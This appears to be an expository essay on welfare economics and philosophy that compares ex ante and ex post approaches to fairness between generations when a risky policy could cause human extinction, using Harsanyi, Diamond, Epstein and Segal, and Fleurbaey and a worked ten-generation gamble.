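# Ex ante and ex post equity between generations when a risk could end all later ones

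## Two places to apply equity: expectations and outcomes

Intergenerational equity is fairness in how benefits and burdens are divided among people who live at different times. Most researchers who study it assume that later generations will exist and ask how well off they will be. But some policies put the existence of later generations in doubt. Developing a new technology, for example, might make every later generation much richer, or it might end humanity. Judging such a policy requires a view about fairness between generations, a view about risk, and a way to combine the two.

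Ex ante equity applies fairness to what each generation can expect before anyone knows how the risk will turn out. Ex post equity applies it to how well-being is distributed across generations in each possible outcome. Two people who care equally about the future and agree on every probability can still rank the same two policies in opposite orders, because one applies fairness to expectations and the other to outcomes.

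### Utilities, prospects and priority

In this literature, utility measures how well a person's life goes. In *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015) set zero utility at the level where a person is indifferent between having that life and not existing. They also assume that everyone lives for a single period, so each period is one generation. Treating each generation as one person simplifies things further and loses little for now.

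A state of the world is one complete way the uncertainty could resolve. A prospect is a list of what each person or generation gets in each state, along with each state's probability. If a generation gets a utility of 4 in one state and 0 in another, equally likely state, its expected utility is 2.

A social welfare function combines everybody's utilities into a single score, with higher scores for better situations. In *Well-Being and Equity*, Adler defends using this method to judge government policy instead of cost-benefit analysis, the dominant method, on the ground that cost-benefit analysis is insensitive to how well-being is distributed. A social welfare function can be sensitive to distribution, but the simplest one, utilitarianism, is not. It adds up utilities, so two generations at 1 and 9 score 10, the same as two generations at 5 and 5.

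Anyone who thinks the second pair is better off is relying on something like the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle. According to this principle, moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if none is lost and the giver does not end up below the receiver. Moving 4 units from the generation at 9 to the generation at 1 is such a transfer, and it leaves the utilitarian sum unchanged.

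One way to apply the principle is to transform each utility with a priority function, φ, before adding. The function has to be increasing, so that more utility is always better, and concave, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. With the square root, for example, a rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score, while a rise from 8 to 9 adds only about 0.17. The unequal pair (1, 9) scores √1 + √9 = 4, and the equal pair (5, 5) scores 2√5, about 4.47.

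Those scores are hard to interpret as amounts, so economists often convert them back into utility. The equally distributed equivalent (EDE) of a distribution is the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. For the pair at 1 and 9, the average of the two square roots is 2, so the EDE is 2 squared, or 4. The average utility is 5, so under the square root the inequality is as bad as losing a fifth of the two generations' total utility.

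### Average first, or judge first

None of this yet says what to do when the utilities are uncertain. Suppose that there are two generations, and that a fair coin decides what happens to them. Consider three prospects, with the first generation's utility written first in each pair:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fate | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Opposite fates | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
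| Fixed winner | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Someone who averages over the states before judging fairness looks at the last column, where same fate and opposite fates are identical and only fixed winner is unfair. Someone who judges fairness in each state before averaging looks at the two middle columns, where same fate is the only prospect that never produces inequality. Opposite fates and fixed winner both leave one generation at 1 and the other at 0 however the coin lands, so they are equally bad if it makes no difference which generation gets the 1.

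Opposite fates and fixed winner come from a short comment that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967. According to Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), Diamond thought it obvious that society should choose the coin toss, because it gives both people a "fair shake". Mongin and Pivato point out that the example is as much a problem for egalitarians as for the utilitarians Diamond was criticizing, since an egalitarian who looks only at outcomes has no reason to prefer the toss either.

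The two orders can also lead to opposite choices. In another of Mongin and Pivato's examples, a coin decides which of two people gets 9 and which gets 81 under one policy, or which gets 25 and which gets 64 under the other. Each person expects 45 from the first policy and 44.5 from the second. Averaging before applying equity favours the first policy, because the two people's expectations are equal under both policies and slightly higher under the first. If we instead add the square roots of the two amounts in each state, the first policy scores 3 + 9 = 12 whichever way the coin falls, and the second scores 5 + 8 = 13. Ex post equity therefore favours the second policy, even though both people expect less from it.

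In symbols, with $p(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ and $u_i(s)$ for what generation $i$ gets in it, the two scores are

$$\sum_i \varphi\Big(\sum_s p(s)\,u_i(s)\Big) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_s p(s) \sum_i \varphi\big(u_i(s)\big).$$

The first is ex ante prioritarianism and the second is summed ex post prioritarianism, the simplest of the ex post criteria. The first applies φ to each generation's average utility over states, while the second applies it to the utilities before averaging.

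### Why a plain sum removes the question

Take φ away and the difference goes with it:

$$\sum_i \sum_s p(s)\,u_i(s) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_i u_i(s).$$

Both sides add the same products, the left row by row and the right column by column. Same fate gives a total of 2 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 1. Opposite fates and fixed winner always give a total of 1. Utilitarianism ranks all three equally, so a utilitarian never has to decide whether fairness applies to expectations or to outcomes.

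Berger and Emmerling (2017), in *Welfare as Simple(x) Equity Equivalents*, generalize this. Well-being can be uneven across people, across time and across states of the world, and they treat all three in the same way. For each dimension, they choose a function that captures how much unevenness matters and use it to find the constant level that would be as good as the actual spread. Across people, this level is the EDE. Across states, it is the certainty equivalent from the theory of risk, the sure amount that is as good as the gamble. A welfare criterion then collapses the dimensions one at a time, in any order. Collapsing people first and states last gives the expected EDE criterion, which takes the expected value of the EDE across states (or, if society is also averse to risk, its certainty equivalent). Collapsing states first and people last gives ex ante egalitarianism.

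Their first proposition is that the order makes no difference when the same function is used for both risk and inequality. Utilitarianism is the case where both functions are linear in utility. The result also covers summed ex post prioritarianism, which in effect uses the square root for risk as well as for inequality. It adds up transformed utilities, and sums and averages of those can be taken in either order, as before.

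When the functions differ, the size of the gap depends on how people's fortunes are linked. Berger and Emmerling's illustration has two countries and two equally likely states. In one case, the countries consume 10 and 20 in the first state, and 20 and 10 in the second. With a much stronger aversion to risk than to inequality (coefficients of 2 and 0.7), collapsing countries first gives a welfare level of 14.4, because the world as a whole faces no risk. Collapsing states first gives 13.3, because each country on its own does face risk. In the other case, one country consumes twice as much as the other in both states, and the two orders give the same welfare level.

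The coin-toss prospects behave in the same way. If society is neutral about risk in utility and uses the square root for inequality, same fate is worth ½ and fixed winner is worth ¼ in either order. Only the value of opposite fates depends on the order, falling from ½ when states come first to ¼ when people come first.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

If a plain sum makes the problem disappear, one might ask what reasons there are to use it or an alternative. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. The economist John Harsanyi provided the argument for summing.

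Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, began from the view then standard among economists, that social welfare should rise when someone gains and nobody loses, and that nothing more can be laid down about its form. He showed that risk changes this. His theorem has three premises:

- Each individual's preferences between risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, they rank all prospects, they do so without sudden jumps, and they treat equally good components of a gamble as interchangeable.
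- The preferences of whoever judges on society's behalf obey the same axioms.
- The judge respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the judge; if someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, the judge prefers it too.

It follows that the judge's score for a prospect is a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, with positive weights.

Unanimity means that the judge's score can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. Under expected utility theory, a coin toss between two prospects gives each individual an expected utility halfway between those of the two prospects, and the judge's score must be halfway as well. A score that always meets this condition has no curvature, so it must be a weighted sum. The square root fails this test on opposite fates. The toss gives each generation an expectation of ½, so each is indifferent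 between the toss and a sure ½, and the judge would have to be indifferent too. But a sure ½ each scores 2√½, about 1.41, while the toss yields a score of 1 whichever side comes up. Any criterion that gives extra weight to the worse off must therefore violate one of the three premises, and Diamond objected to the second.

Mongin and Pivato describe a few ways in which Harsanyi's conclusion is weaker than utilitarianism. The weights need not be equal. They also depend on the utility scale chosen for each person, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone specifies how to compare one person's utility with another's. Amartya Sen raised a deeper doubt about what the utilities measure. Expected utility theory derives them from choices between gambles, so they reflect attitudes to risk but may not also measure how well a life goes. Mongin and Pivato think critics have made too much of this,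 because the axioms allow utility to differ from well-being without showing that it does, and further axioms can link the two. The doubt is less pressing here because Fleurbaey and Zuber start from utility numbers that already stand for well-being.

Finally, the theorem is limited to cases where everyone shares the same probabilities. Mongin proved in 1995 that the three premises contradict each other when people disagree both about how likely the states are and about what they want. Generations that do not exist yet have no beliefs to disagree with, and the examples here stipulate the probabilities.

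### Extinction as a reason to discount

The individuals in Harsanyi's theorem can also be successive generations. The weights are then discount factors, which set how much a later generation's utility counts relative to an earlier one's. Equal weights seem the obvious choice. The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that giving less weight to later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Henry Sidgwick had said much the same in *The Methods of Ethics*, with the reservation that the effects of present actions on posterity, and posterity's existence itself, are less certain.

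Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal made an argument of that reservation in 1979. Give every generation's utility full weight if the generation exists, and count nothing if it does not. Suppose that generation $t$ will exist with probability $e^{-\delta t}$, and that the risk to its existence is independent of how well off it would be. Then the expected value of the plain, undiscounted sum of utilities is

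$$\sum_t e^{-\delta t}\, E[u_t],$$

where $E[u_t]$ is what generation $t$ can expect if it comes to exist. This has exactly the form of a sum discounted at the rate δ. The discount factor is nothing more than the generation's chance of existing. With a 1 per cent risk of extinction between each generation and the next, the tenth generation after the present one counts for 90 per cent and the hundredth for 37 per cent, and nobody has treated either of them as less important.

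Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) make the argument impartial in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*. Harsanyi had also asked what a person would choose for society if they had an equal chance of being anybody in it. That equal chance is impossible with an endless line of generations, because nobody can draw fairly from an infinite list. With extinction risk, each potential person can have the same chance of being selected, given that their generation comes to exist, and the lottery makes sense as long as the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per generation, the expected number of generations is 100. Chichilnisky and colleagues also need utility to have an upper and a lower bound, and they assign non-existence a utility of 0.

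The argument justifies discounting only at the rate at which humanity is in danger. They note that a discount rate of 2 per cent a year makes a life that starts 35 years from now worth half of an identical life that starts today. To defend that rate on Dasgupta and Heal's grounds, one would have to believe that humanity has about an even chance of lasting another 35 years. (All this concerns later well-being. How much to discount later income, when later people may be richer, is a separate matter that belongs with climate policy.)

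Chichilnisky and colleagues consider the slow brightening of the sun, asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, and assume that human action has a negligible effect on these hazards. They note that Dasgupta and Heal's analysis leaves out policies that change the risk of extinction. This omission is harmless for a natural background hazard, because the survival probabilities are the same whatever anyone decides. But when a policy increases wealth and also raises the risk of extinction, the survival probabilities differ between the options. Choosing a discount factor in advance would then settle part of the question that comparing the options was supposed to answer.

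### The ten-generation gamble

In a small example, there are ten generations. The one alive now has utility 1 whatever happens. If it plays safe, the nine later generations also get 1 each. If it gambles, humanity dies out with probability $p$ and the nine never exist; otherwise, each of them gets 3.

| | Probability | Living generation | Each of nine later generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
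| Safe course | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Gamble, success | 1 − p | 1 | 3 | 28 |
| Gamble, extinction | p | 1 | never exists, counted as 0 | 1 |

Each way of applying equity implies a break-even extinction probability, the value of $p$ at which the gamble and the safe course are equally good. A criterion with a high break-even accepts a lot of risk for the sake of later wealth. For utilitarianism the calculation is

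$$p + 28(1-p) = 10,$$

so that $27p = 18$ and $p = 2/3$. A utilitarian takes the gamble at any extinction risk below two in three.

The figure depends on the size of the prize but not on the number of later generations. Each later generation expects $3(1-p)$ from the gamble and 1 from the safe course, so adding generations does not change the $p$ at which the two are equal. If success brought 10 instead of 3, a utilitarian would accept extinction risks of up to 90 per cent.

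The living generation has nothing at stake in this example. This is unrealistic, since a catastrophe that prevented all later generations would usually kill the present one, but it keeps the focus on the people who may never exist and stops self-interest from affecting the comparison. Either all nine later generations exist or none do, as in the same-fate case, while the living generation is secure.

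Counting the missing generations as 0 is a provisional and contestable assumption. Fleurbaey and Zuber set zero at the level where a person is indifferent between living and not existing, so it may seem natural to give the same number to a life at that level and to no life at all. Including nine zeros for the generations that never come does not change a sum, but it does change an average. In the extinction state, the average is 0.1 with the zeros and 1 without them.

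## Equity applied to expected well-being

Diamond's objection to Harsanyi starts from a good that only one person can have. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) illustrates it with a donated kidney. Two patients need the kidney equally, would benefit equally from it and have waited equally long. Whether the hospital gives it to the first patient outright or tosses a coin, one patient gets the kidney and the other goes without. Many people still think the toss is better, because it gives even the loser a chance of getting the kidney.

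Harsanyi's second premise, that society's preferences obey expected utility theory, rules out this judgement. Under the theory's independence axiom, replacing one part of a lottery with an equally good one leaves the lottery exactly as good as before. So if giving the kidney to either patient is equally good, the toss must be exactly as good as giving it to the first patient. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's article, Diamond (1967) objected to applying this axiom to society because it considers only the final state and ignores the process of choosing.

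The intuition is much older than the economics. Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992) cites the trial of Holmes, a seaman who took part in forcing passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have drawn lots, since only a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing. He also thought that lots guard against partiality, which is a separate argument. It holds even if equal chances have no value in themselves, whereas Diamond's objection requires that they do.

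### Priority for those who expect less

Ex ante prioritarianism, which adds up φ of each generation's expected utility, matches Diamond's view. If φ is the square root, same fate and opposite fates both score 2√½, about 1.41, because each generation's expected utility is ½ in either case. Fixed winner scores √1 + √0 = 1, so it ranks below the other two.

Each generation, judging only by its own prospects, is indifferent between "opposite fates" and "same fate", and ex ante prioritarianism likewise ranks them equally. The tie may look odd to someone who dislikes unequal outcomes, since "opposite fates" always produces one and "same fate" never does. Ex ante prioritarianism also satisfies ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better if everyone's expected utility is higher in it, because every term in the sum then rises. A large part of its appeal is that it never ranks a prospect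 higher when everyone's expected utility is lower in it.

Bradley and Stefánsson work out when a criterion that respects ex ante Pareto favours the toss. They compare what the half chance is worth to each person with the EDE of giving the good to one person outright. In the coin-toss prospects, the half chance is worth ½ and the EDE of the fixed winner prospect is ¼, so the criterion favours the toss. More generally, if everyone has the same attitude to risk, the criterion favours the toss exactly when society is more averse to inequality than individuals are to risk.

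A strictly concave φ does not always favour the toss. In one of their examples, the two patients dislike risk so much that each values a half chance of the kidney at only a quarter of the kidney itself. The toss then produces half the total benefit of giving the kidney to one of them outright, so a planner who adds up benefits should give it outright. A planner who takes the square root of each patient's benefit before adding gets 2√¼ = 1 from the toss, the same as from giving the kidney outright. Such strong aversion to risk falls outside expected utility theory, in which a half chance of a utility of 1 is always worth ½. Within the theory, any strictly concave φ favours the toss.

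### Epstein and Segal's quadratic criterion

Epstein and Segal asked how much of Harsanyi's theorem survives if society prefers the toss. They kept expected utility for individuals, respect for unanimity and the requirement that society's ranking has no sudden jumps. In place of independence they put two other conditions:

- **Randomization preference.** If two prospects are equally good for society, but one person prefers the first and another prefers the second, then a fair toss between them is better than either. This contradicts independence, which would make the toss exactly as good as either.
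- **Mixture symmetry.** If two prospects are equally good for society, then a lottery that gives the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3 is as good as one with the probabilities swapped. The same holds for any other pair of probabilities. This is weaker than independence, which would make all of these lotteries equally good.

The argument for mixture symmetry is that when two sets of competing claims balance, tilting the odds towards one set should be no better than tilting them equally far towards the other. Epstein and Segal proved that society's score must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. If everyone counts alike and utilities are positive, an example is

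$$W = \lambda \sum_i U_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} U_i U_j, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1,$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s expected utility. At λ = 1 this would be the square of the total, which ranks prospects just as utilitarianism does. At λ = 0, with two people, it is twice the product of their expected utilities, so Diamond's toss scores ½ and fixed winner scores 0. For any λ in the range, the score rises with the average expectation and falls with the variance of expectations across people.

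Ex ante prioritarianism does not belong to this family, although both give the same answer in Diamond's example. If prospects are scored by summing the square roots of people's expected utilities, (1, 1) and (4, 0) are equally good, with a score of 2 each. A lottery with a 1/4 chance of the first pair and a 3/4 chance of the second gives expectations of 3.25 and 0.25, which score 2.30. Swapping the odds gives expectations of 1.75 and 0.75, which score 2.19. Under mixture symmetry, the two lotteries would have to be equally good. The quadratic form has a drawback when the people are generations, because the value of a gain to one of them depends on what all the others expect. A society deciding how much to do for its grandchildren would have to estimate the prospects of people living thousands of years later. In a prioritarian sum, generations whose prospects are the same under every option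 do not affect the comparison.

### The gamble at two in three

In the ten-generation gamble, the living generation has 1 whatever happens. Each later generation has 1 on the safe course, or expects 3(1 − p) from the gamble if never existing counts as 0. Under the square root, the safe course scores 10, and the break-even extinction probability solves

$$1 + 9\sqrt{3(1-p)} = 10.$$

The square root must equal 1, so $3(1-p) = 1$ and $p = 2/3$. This is the utilitarian figure.

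The two criteria agree because all nine later generations face the same prospect, so there is no inequality in their expectations to correct. At an extinction risk of one in three, each of them expects 2. A utilitarian scores the gamble at 19 and an ex ante prioritarian scores it at 13.7, while both score the safe course at 10. The square root reduces the gamble's lead because the later generations expect more than the living one, but it cannot reverse that lead.

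A different priority function would give the same threshold of 2/3. At any risk below 2/3, the gamble raises the expectations of all nine later generations without lowering the living generation's. At any higher risk, it lowers the expectations of all nine. Every criterion that respects unanimous expectations, including Epstein and Segal's, must therefore switch from accepting the gamble to rejecting it at 2/3. Concern for equal expectations, however strong, gives a society no additional reason to avoid extinction here.

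Priority does make a difference if the later generations expect unequal amounts. Suppose that success gives 7 to each of the first three later generations and 1 to each of the last six. The nine still get 27 in total, so the utilitarian break-even stays at 2/3. The ex ante prioritarian one solves

$$1 + 3\sqrt{7(1-p)} + 6\sqrt{1-p} = 10,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.58. The last six generations gain nothing from success and bear the same risk as the others, and the square root gives their loss extra weight. The added caution comes entirely from the way the gamble divides its benefits. It would be just as large if the bad outcome left the nine generations alive with a utility of 0.

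### Paying for a coin toss

The most common complaint about ex ante criteria is that they can recommend a prospect that turns out worse however the uncertainty resolves. Suppose that holding the toss uses up some of the prize, so that the winner gets 0.9 instead of 1:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities | Ex ante prioritarian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed winner | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
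| Costly toss | 0.9, 0 | 0, 0.9 | 0.45, 0.45 | 1.34 |

If the coin lands heads, the costly toss leaves the first generation with less than fixed winner does and the second with the same. If it lands tails, one generation has 0.9 and the other nothing, which is worse than 1 and nothing if it does not matter which generation gets which amount. Statewise dominance, the principle that a prospect with a better outcome in every state is better, therefore favours fixed winner, whereas ex ante prioritarianism favours the costly toss.

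If φ is the square root, the toss ranks higher as long as the prize is above ½. A society could therefore give up almost half of a good to share the chance of getting it, even though it knows in advance that the result will be worse whichever side comes up. A less curved φ reduces the loss that society will accept, but every strictly concave φ allows some loss.

Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a reply suggested by the philosopher John Broome, that the table describes the outcomes incompletely. Getting a good after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it because an official picked you. If the fair procedure is valuable, its value belongs in the description of each outcome, and the toss may then be better in both states despite the loss it involves. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but they point out that somebody still has to say how to redescribe the outcomes without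 contradiction.

One reply is that fair treatment makes people's lives go better. But the utilities in these examples already include everything that makes a life go well, so if being treated fairly adds to the winner's utility, the 0.9 includes that addition and the objection stands. The other reply is that fairness is good without being good for anybody in particular. This keeps dominance but lets the value of an outcome depend on something besides the utilities in it. It also makes dominance much less demanding, since a planner could defend almost any choice by finding a further feature of the outcomes to value. This reply therefore works best for someone who already has an independent account of what fairness is worth. The square root is hard to believe as such an account, because it makes fairness worth up to half the good.

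### Tossing again

Carrying out the plan is also a problem. Beforehand, the planner scores a free coin toss at 1.41 and giving the good to the first generation at 1, so she tosses. The coin lands heads, which means the first generation should get the good. But if she now evaluates the options afresh, giving it to the first generation still scores 1 and a new toss scores 1.41, so she tosses again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so nobody ever gets the good.

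Foresight alone does not let a planner carry out a coin toss she prefers. Bradley and Stefánsson (2025) give an example with three people in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. The planner can give a good to the first person, or toss a coin between the other two, with a small loss to whoever wins. She prefers the toss beforehand, but once the coin has landed, she prefers to give the good to the first person because that avoids the loss. If she anticipates this change of mind, she knows she would never act on the result, so she gives the good to the first person from the start.

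The trouble comes from assuming that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Decision theorists call this assumption consequentialism, in a narrower sense than the moral theory of that name. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued against it for individuals whose preferences depart from expected utility theory. On his view, a risk that someone has already borne can still affect what they should do next. Epstein and Segal think the case against consequentialism is even stronger for a society that cares about fair procedures. Two people who have equal claims before the toss no longer have equal claims once one of them has won.

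The planner scores each remaining option together with the branch that did not occur, in which the coin would have landed tails and the second generation would have got the good. Giving the good to the first generation after heads therefore gives each generation an overall chance of ½, which scores 1.41. Tossing again after heads would give the first generation an overall chance of only ¼ and the second a chance of ¾, which scores 1.37, so the planner keeps the result of the first toss.

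Epstein and Segal apply the same idea to a case with more to distribute. Two people share two units of money and one indivisible unit of health, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it. A person's first unit of money is worth 2 and the second adds 1. Society ranks plans by the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. The winner then gets 12 and the loser 2, so each has an expected utility of 7. Giving all the money to whoever loses the toss would lower both expected utilities to 6.5.

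After the toss, though, a planner who multiplies the actual utilities gets 12 × 2 = 24 from the plan and 10 × 3 = 30 from giving the loser all the money. She breaks the plan. If she includes the branch that did not happen, her score becomes

$$u_1u_2 + 12u_1 + 2u_2,$$

where person 1 is the winner. The plan now scores 172 and the deviation 156. The winner's utility has the larger extra weight because the winner would have had only 2 if the coin had landed the other way, while the loser would have had 12.

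So plans can be consistent over time even when society's preferences don't follow expected utility. Fleurbaey and Zuber cite possible time-consistency problems as a reason to prefer an ex post approach, and they note that Epstein and Segal acknowledge them. These problems can arise for a planner who uses the same social welfare function before and after the toss, but not for one who updates the function as Epstein and Segal propose. A better argument against ex ante criteria is that this updating is hard to accept.

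For one thing, the planner has to remember everything that might have happened. Suppose that a society takes the ten-generation gamble at an extinction risk of ½ and survives. It can now move utility between the living generation and the later ones without loss. A planner who looked only at the present would make them equal. A planner who remembers the risk has to equalize what they expected before it resolved. The living generation would have had 1 in the extinction state and the others nothing, so with $u_L$ for the living generation's utility and $u_F$ for that of each later one,

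$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 u_L = \tfrac12 u_F, \quad \text{or} \quad u_F = u_L + 1.$$

Each later generation should end up with 1 more than the living one, as compensation for a catastrophe that did not happen. Someone who takes past risks seriously may accept this, but it means that a government centuries from now could not settle a question of fairness without knowing what dangers its predecessors had faced and how likely each had been.

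The planner also needs to know from what point to count people's chances. Harsanyi asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the natural lottery that gives people their genes and circumstances. Epstein and Segal answer that a natural lottery can also provide fairness, and that holding a second lottery after it may make things worse. If surgeons could swap organs without cost or risk, society could draw a healthy person at random and force them to trade organs with a sick one. A utilitarian would be indifferent to this second lottery, but a planner who counts the chances people had before falling ill would reject it.

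But whether a rule is fair can depend on the date from which chances are counted. In another of their examples, an army must draft one of two people who differ only in eye colour. A standing rule of drafting the green-eyed person is already a fair lottery if chances are counted from before birth, but it is favouritism if they are counted from today. Epstein and Segal's theory leaves open which date is right. It has the same gap when applied between generations, so someone could defend fixed winner as perfectly fair on the ground that nobody chose when to be born.

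Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, shows why these drawbacks are difficult to avoid altogether. He studies rules for choosing among the utility allocations available to a society, and proves that any such rule must be utilitarian if it satisfies Pareto optimality and a linearity condition. Roughly, the linearity condition requires a rule to give the same result whether society applies it before or after the uncertainty resolves. A planner who wants a non-utilitarian rule therefore has to let the timing affect the result, or keep track of the past.

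### What the losers had

Bradley and Stefánsson offer a further reason to stick to the result of a toss. They think chances can be valuable in themselves, so a fair toss benefits even the person who loses it, and ignoring the result would take that benefit away. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), a defence of preferences that depart from expected utility theory, makes a related point about individuals. If someone values a prospect in its own right, and not just for its possible outcomes, showing that they end up with worse outcomes does not prove them irrational.

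In the kidney case, the losing patient fairly clearly had a half chance of a transplant. She could know that she had it, and the hospital treated her claim as equal to the other patient's. At the break-even point of the ten-generation gamble, a one-in-three chance of a life at 3 is, under ex ante prioritarianism, as good for a later generation as a certain life at 1. But if humanity dies out, there is no one who had that chance and lost. A defender of the view could answer that the value of a fair chance does not depend on anyone being around to appreciate it, since a patient who died without hearing about the coin toss would still have had a fair chance. But that patient existed and had a claim to the kidney when the coin was tossed.

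Even if generations that never exist can benefit from a chance, Diamond's argument gives little support to the gamble. The toss is fair because the patients' interests conflict and only one can win. Epstein and Segal's randomization preference also applies only when at least one person prefers the first alternative and at least one prefers the second. The nine later generations do not compete with one another, since they all exist or none do, and the living generation is safe in any case. The verdict of 2/3 therefore comes from respect for expectations, not from fairness between rival claims. Whether someone who may never exist has expectations to respect is a question about how to count possible people.

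## Equity applied to realized outcomes

The complaint that ex ante criteria can favour a prospect that is worse in every state applies to more than coin tosses. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) supposes that climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and harm the low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the distribution of well-being is much worse than it would have been without climate change. But because everyone has a chance of gaining, expected utility may not fall for anyone. A planner who considers only expected utilities would then judge climate change harmless, despite knowing that it will make the distribution of well-being much worse.

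First judging the distribution in each state avoids this mistake. But economists use "ex post" for two criteria that lead to very different conclusions about extinction.

### Two criteria with one name

Summed ex post prioritarianism, "the sum" for short, adds up φ of everyone's utility in each state and takes the expected value of the total. Fleurbaey's alternative, the expected EDE criterion, has an extra step. Before averaging over states, the planner converts each state's score back into utility. With $n$ people, the EDE of state $s$ and the value of the whole prospect are

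$$E(s) = \varphi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varphi\big(u_i(s)\big)\Big) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_s p(s)\,E(s).$$

For example, a prospect might give three people utilities of 0, 4 and 16 in one state and 10 each in another, equally likely state. In the first state, the square roots are 0, 2 and 4, which average 2, and squaring that gives an EDE of 4. The EDE in the second state is 10, so the prospect is worth the average, 7, and is as good as a sure 7 for everyone. The sum of the square roots is 6 in the first state and 9.49 in the second, an average of 7.74. A sure 6.66 for everyone would give the same sum, so the sum values the prospect less than the EDE does.

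The two criteria always agree about distributions that involve no risk, because undoing φ does not change which of two distributions has the higher score. They differ only over risky prospects, as the coin-toss examples show:

| Prospect | Sum (heads, tails) | Expected sum | EDE (heads, tails) | Expected EDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fate | 2, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | ½ |
| Opposite fates | 1, 1 | 1 | ¼, ¼ | ¼ |
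| Fixed winner | 1, 1 | 1 | ¼, ¼ | ¼ |

The expected EDE criterion ranks same fate highest, as the only prospect that never produces inequality. The sum ranks all three equally, which is odd for a criterion meant to be averse to inequality. The tie holds for any φ, not just the square root, because every prospect in the table has an expected score of φ(1) + φ(0). Same fate avoids inequality but risks leaving both generations at 0, and under the sum that risk counts against it exactly as much as inequality counts against the other two.

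### Why convert back into utility

Fleurbaey derives the expected EDE criterion from three conditions:

- **Statewise dominance.** This is the principle that ex ante prioritarianism violates by favouring the costly toss.
- **Pareto for no risk.** If nothing is uncertain and everyone is better off, the situation is better.
- **Pareto for equal risk.** If everybody has the same utility as everybody else in each state, the prospect with the higher expected utility is better.

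The derivation is short if we also assume that society's ranking has no sudden jumps. Pareto for no risk then ensures that every distribution has an EDE. By statewise dominance, the planner can replace everyone's utility in each state with that state's EDE without making the prospect better or worse. Everyone in a given state then has the same utility, so Pareto for equal risk applies and the planner has to rank prospects by expected utility, which is now the expected EDE. For opposite fates, the planner replaces both (1, 0) and (0, 1) with (¼, ¼), which gives everyone ¼ for sure.

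This argument does not assume that society itself obeys expected utility theory. It uses the expected value because that is how each individual would weigh a risk that everyone shares. The three conditions also leave open how much inequality matters. Utilitarianism, for example, satisfies them all, with the average as its EDE.

The sum violates Pareto for equal risk. Suppose three people can each have 4 for certain, or can share a coin toss that gives all of them 9 or all of them 0. Each expects 4.5 from the toss. With the square root as the transformation, the sure option scores 6 and the toss only 4.5, so a planner using the sum would refuse the toss even though all three would be better off in expectation. Inequality cannot justify the refusal, because all three get the same amount whichever way the coin lands. Fleurbaey and Zuber call this paternalistic, since it makes society more averse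 to a shared risk than the people who bear it.

A prioritarian could answer that a utility of 0 is especially bad for the person who has it, regardless of what anyone else has, so a risk of this deserves extra weight even if only one person is involved. This position is coherent, but it is about low utility rather than how generations fare compared with one another. Someone who adopted φ out of concern for equity between generations has no reason yet to be more cautious when all of them face the same risk.

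Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011) derive the expected EDE formula in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*. They start from Harsanyi's thought experiment, in which an observer knows neither which person she will be nor what will happen to society. They require her to obey one version of the independence axiom when the social outcome is fixed and only her identity is uncertain, and another when the odds of being each person are fixed and only the outcome is uncertain. She may treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, and φ represents the difference.

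In one example, an observer chooses between giving an indivisible good to one of two people and giving both a compromise that each considers exactly as good as a half chance of the good. An observer with a strictly concave φ prefers the compromise, because giving the good to either person is certain to leave the other without it.

### The gamble at 0.42 and at 0.64

In the ten-generation gamble, with never existing still counted as 0, the states have the following values:

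| | Utilities | Sum of square roots | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe course | ten at 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Gamble, success | one at 1, nine at 3 | 16.59 | 2.752 |
| Gamble, extinction | one at 1, nine at 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Under the sum, the gamble and the safe course are equally good when

$$1 + 9\sqrt{3}\,(1-p) = 10,$$

so $1-p = 1/\sqrt{3}$ and $p$ is about 0.423. Under the expected EDE criterion, the condition is

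$$2.752\,(1-p) + 0.01\,p = 1,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.639. The break-even was 2/3 for both utilitarianism and ex ante prioritarianism, so one ex post criterion nearly agrees with them and the other is far more cautious.

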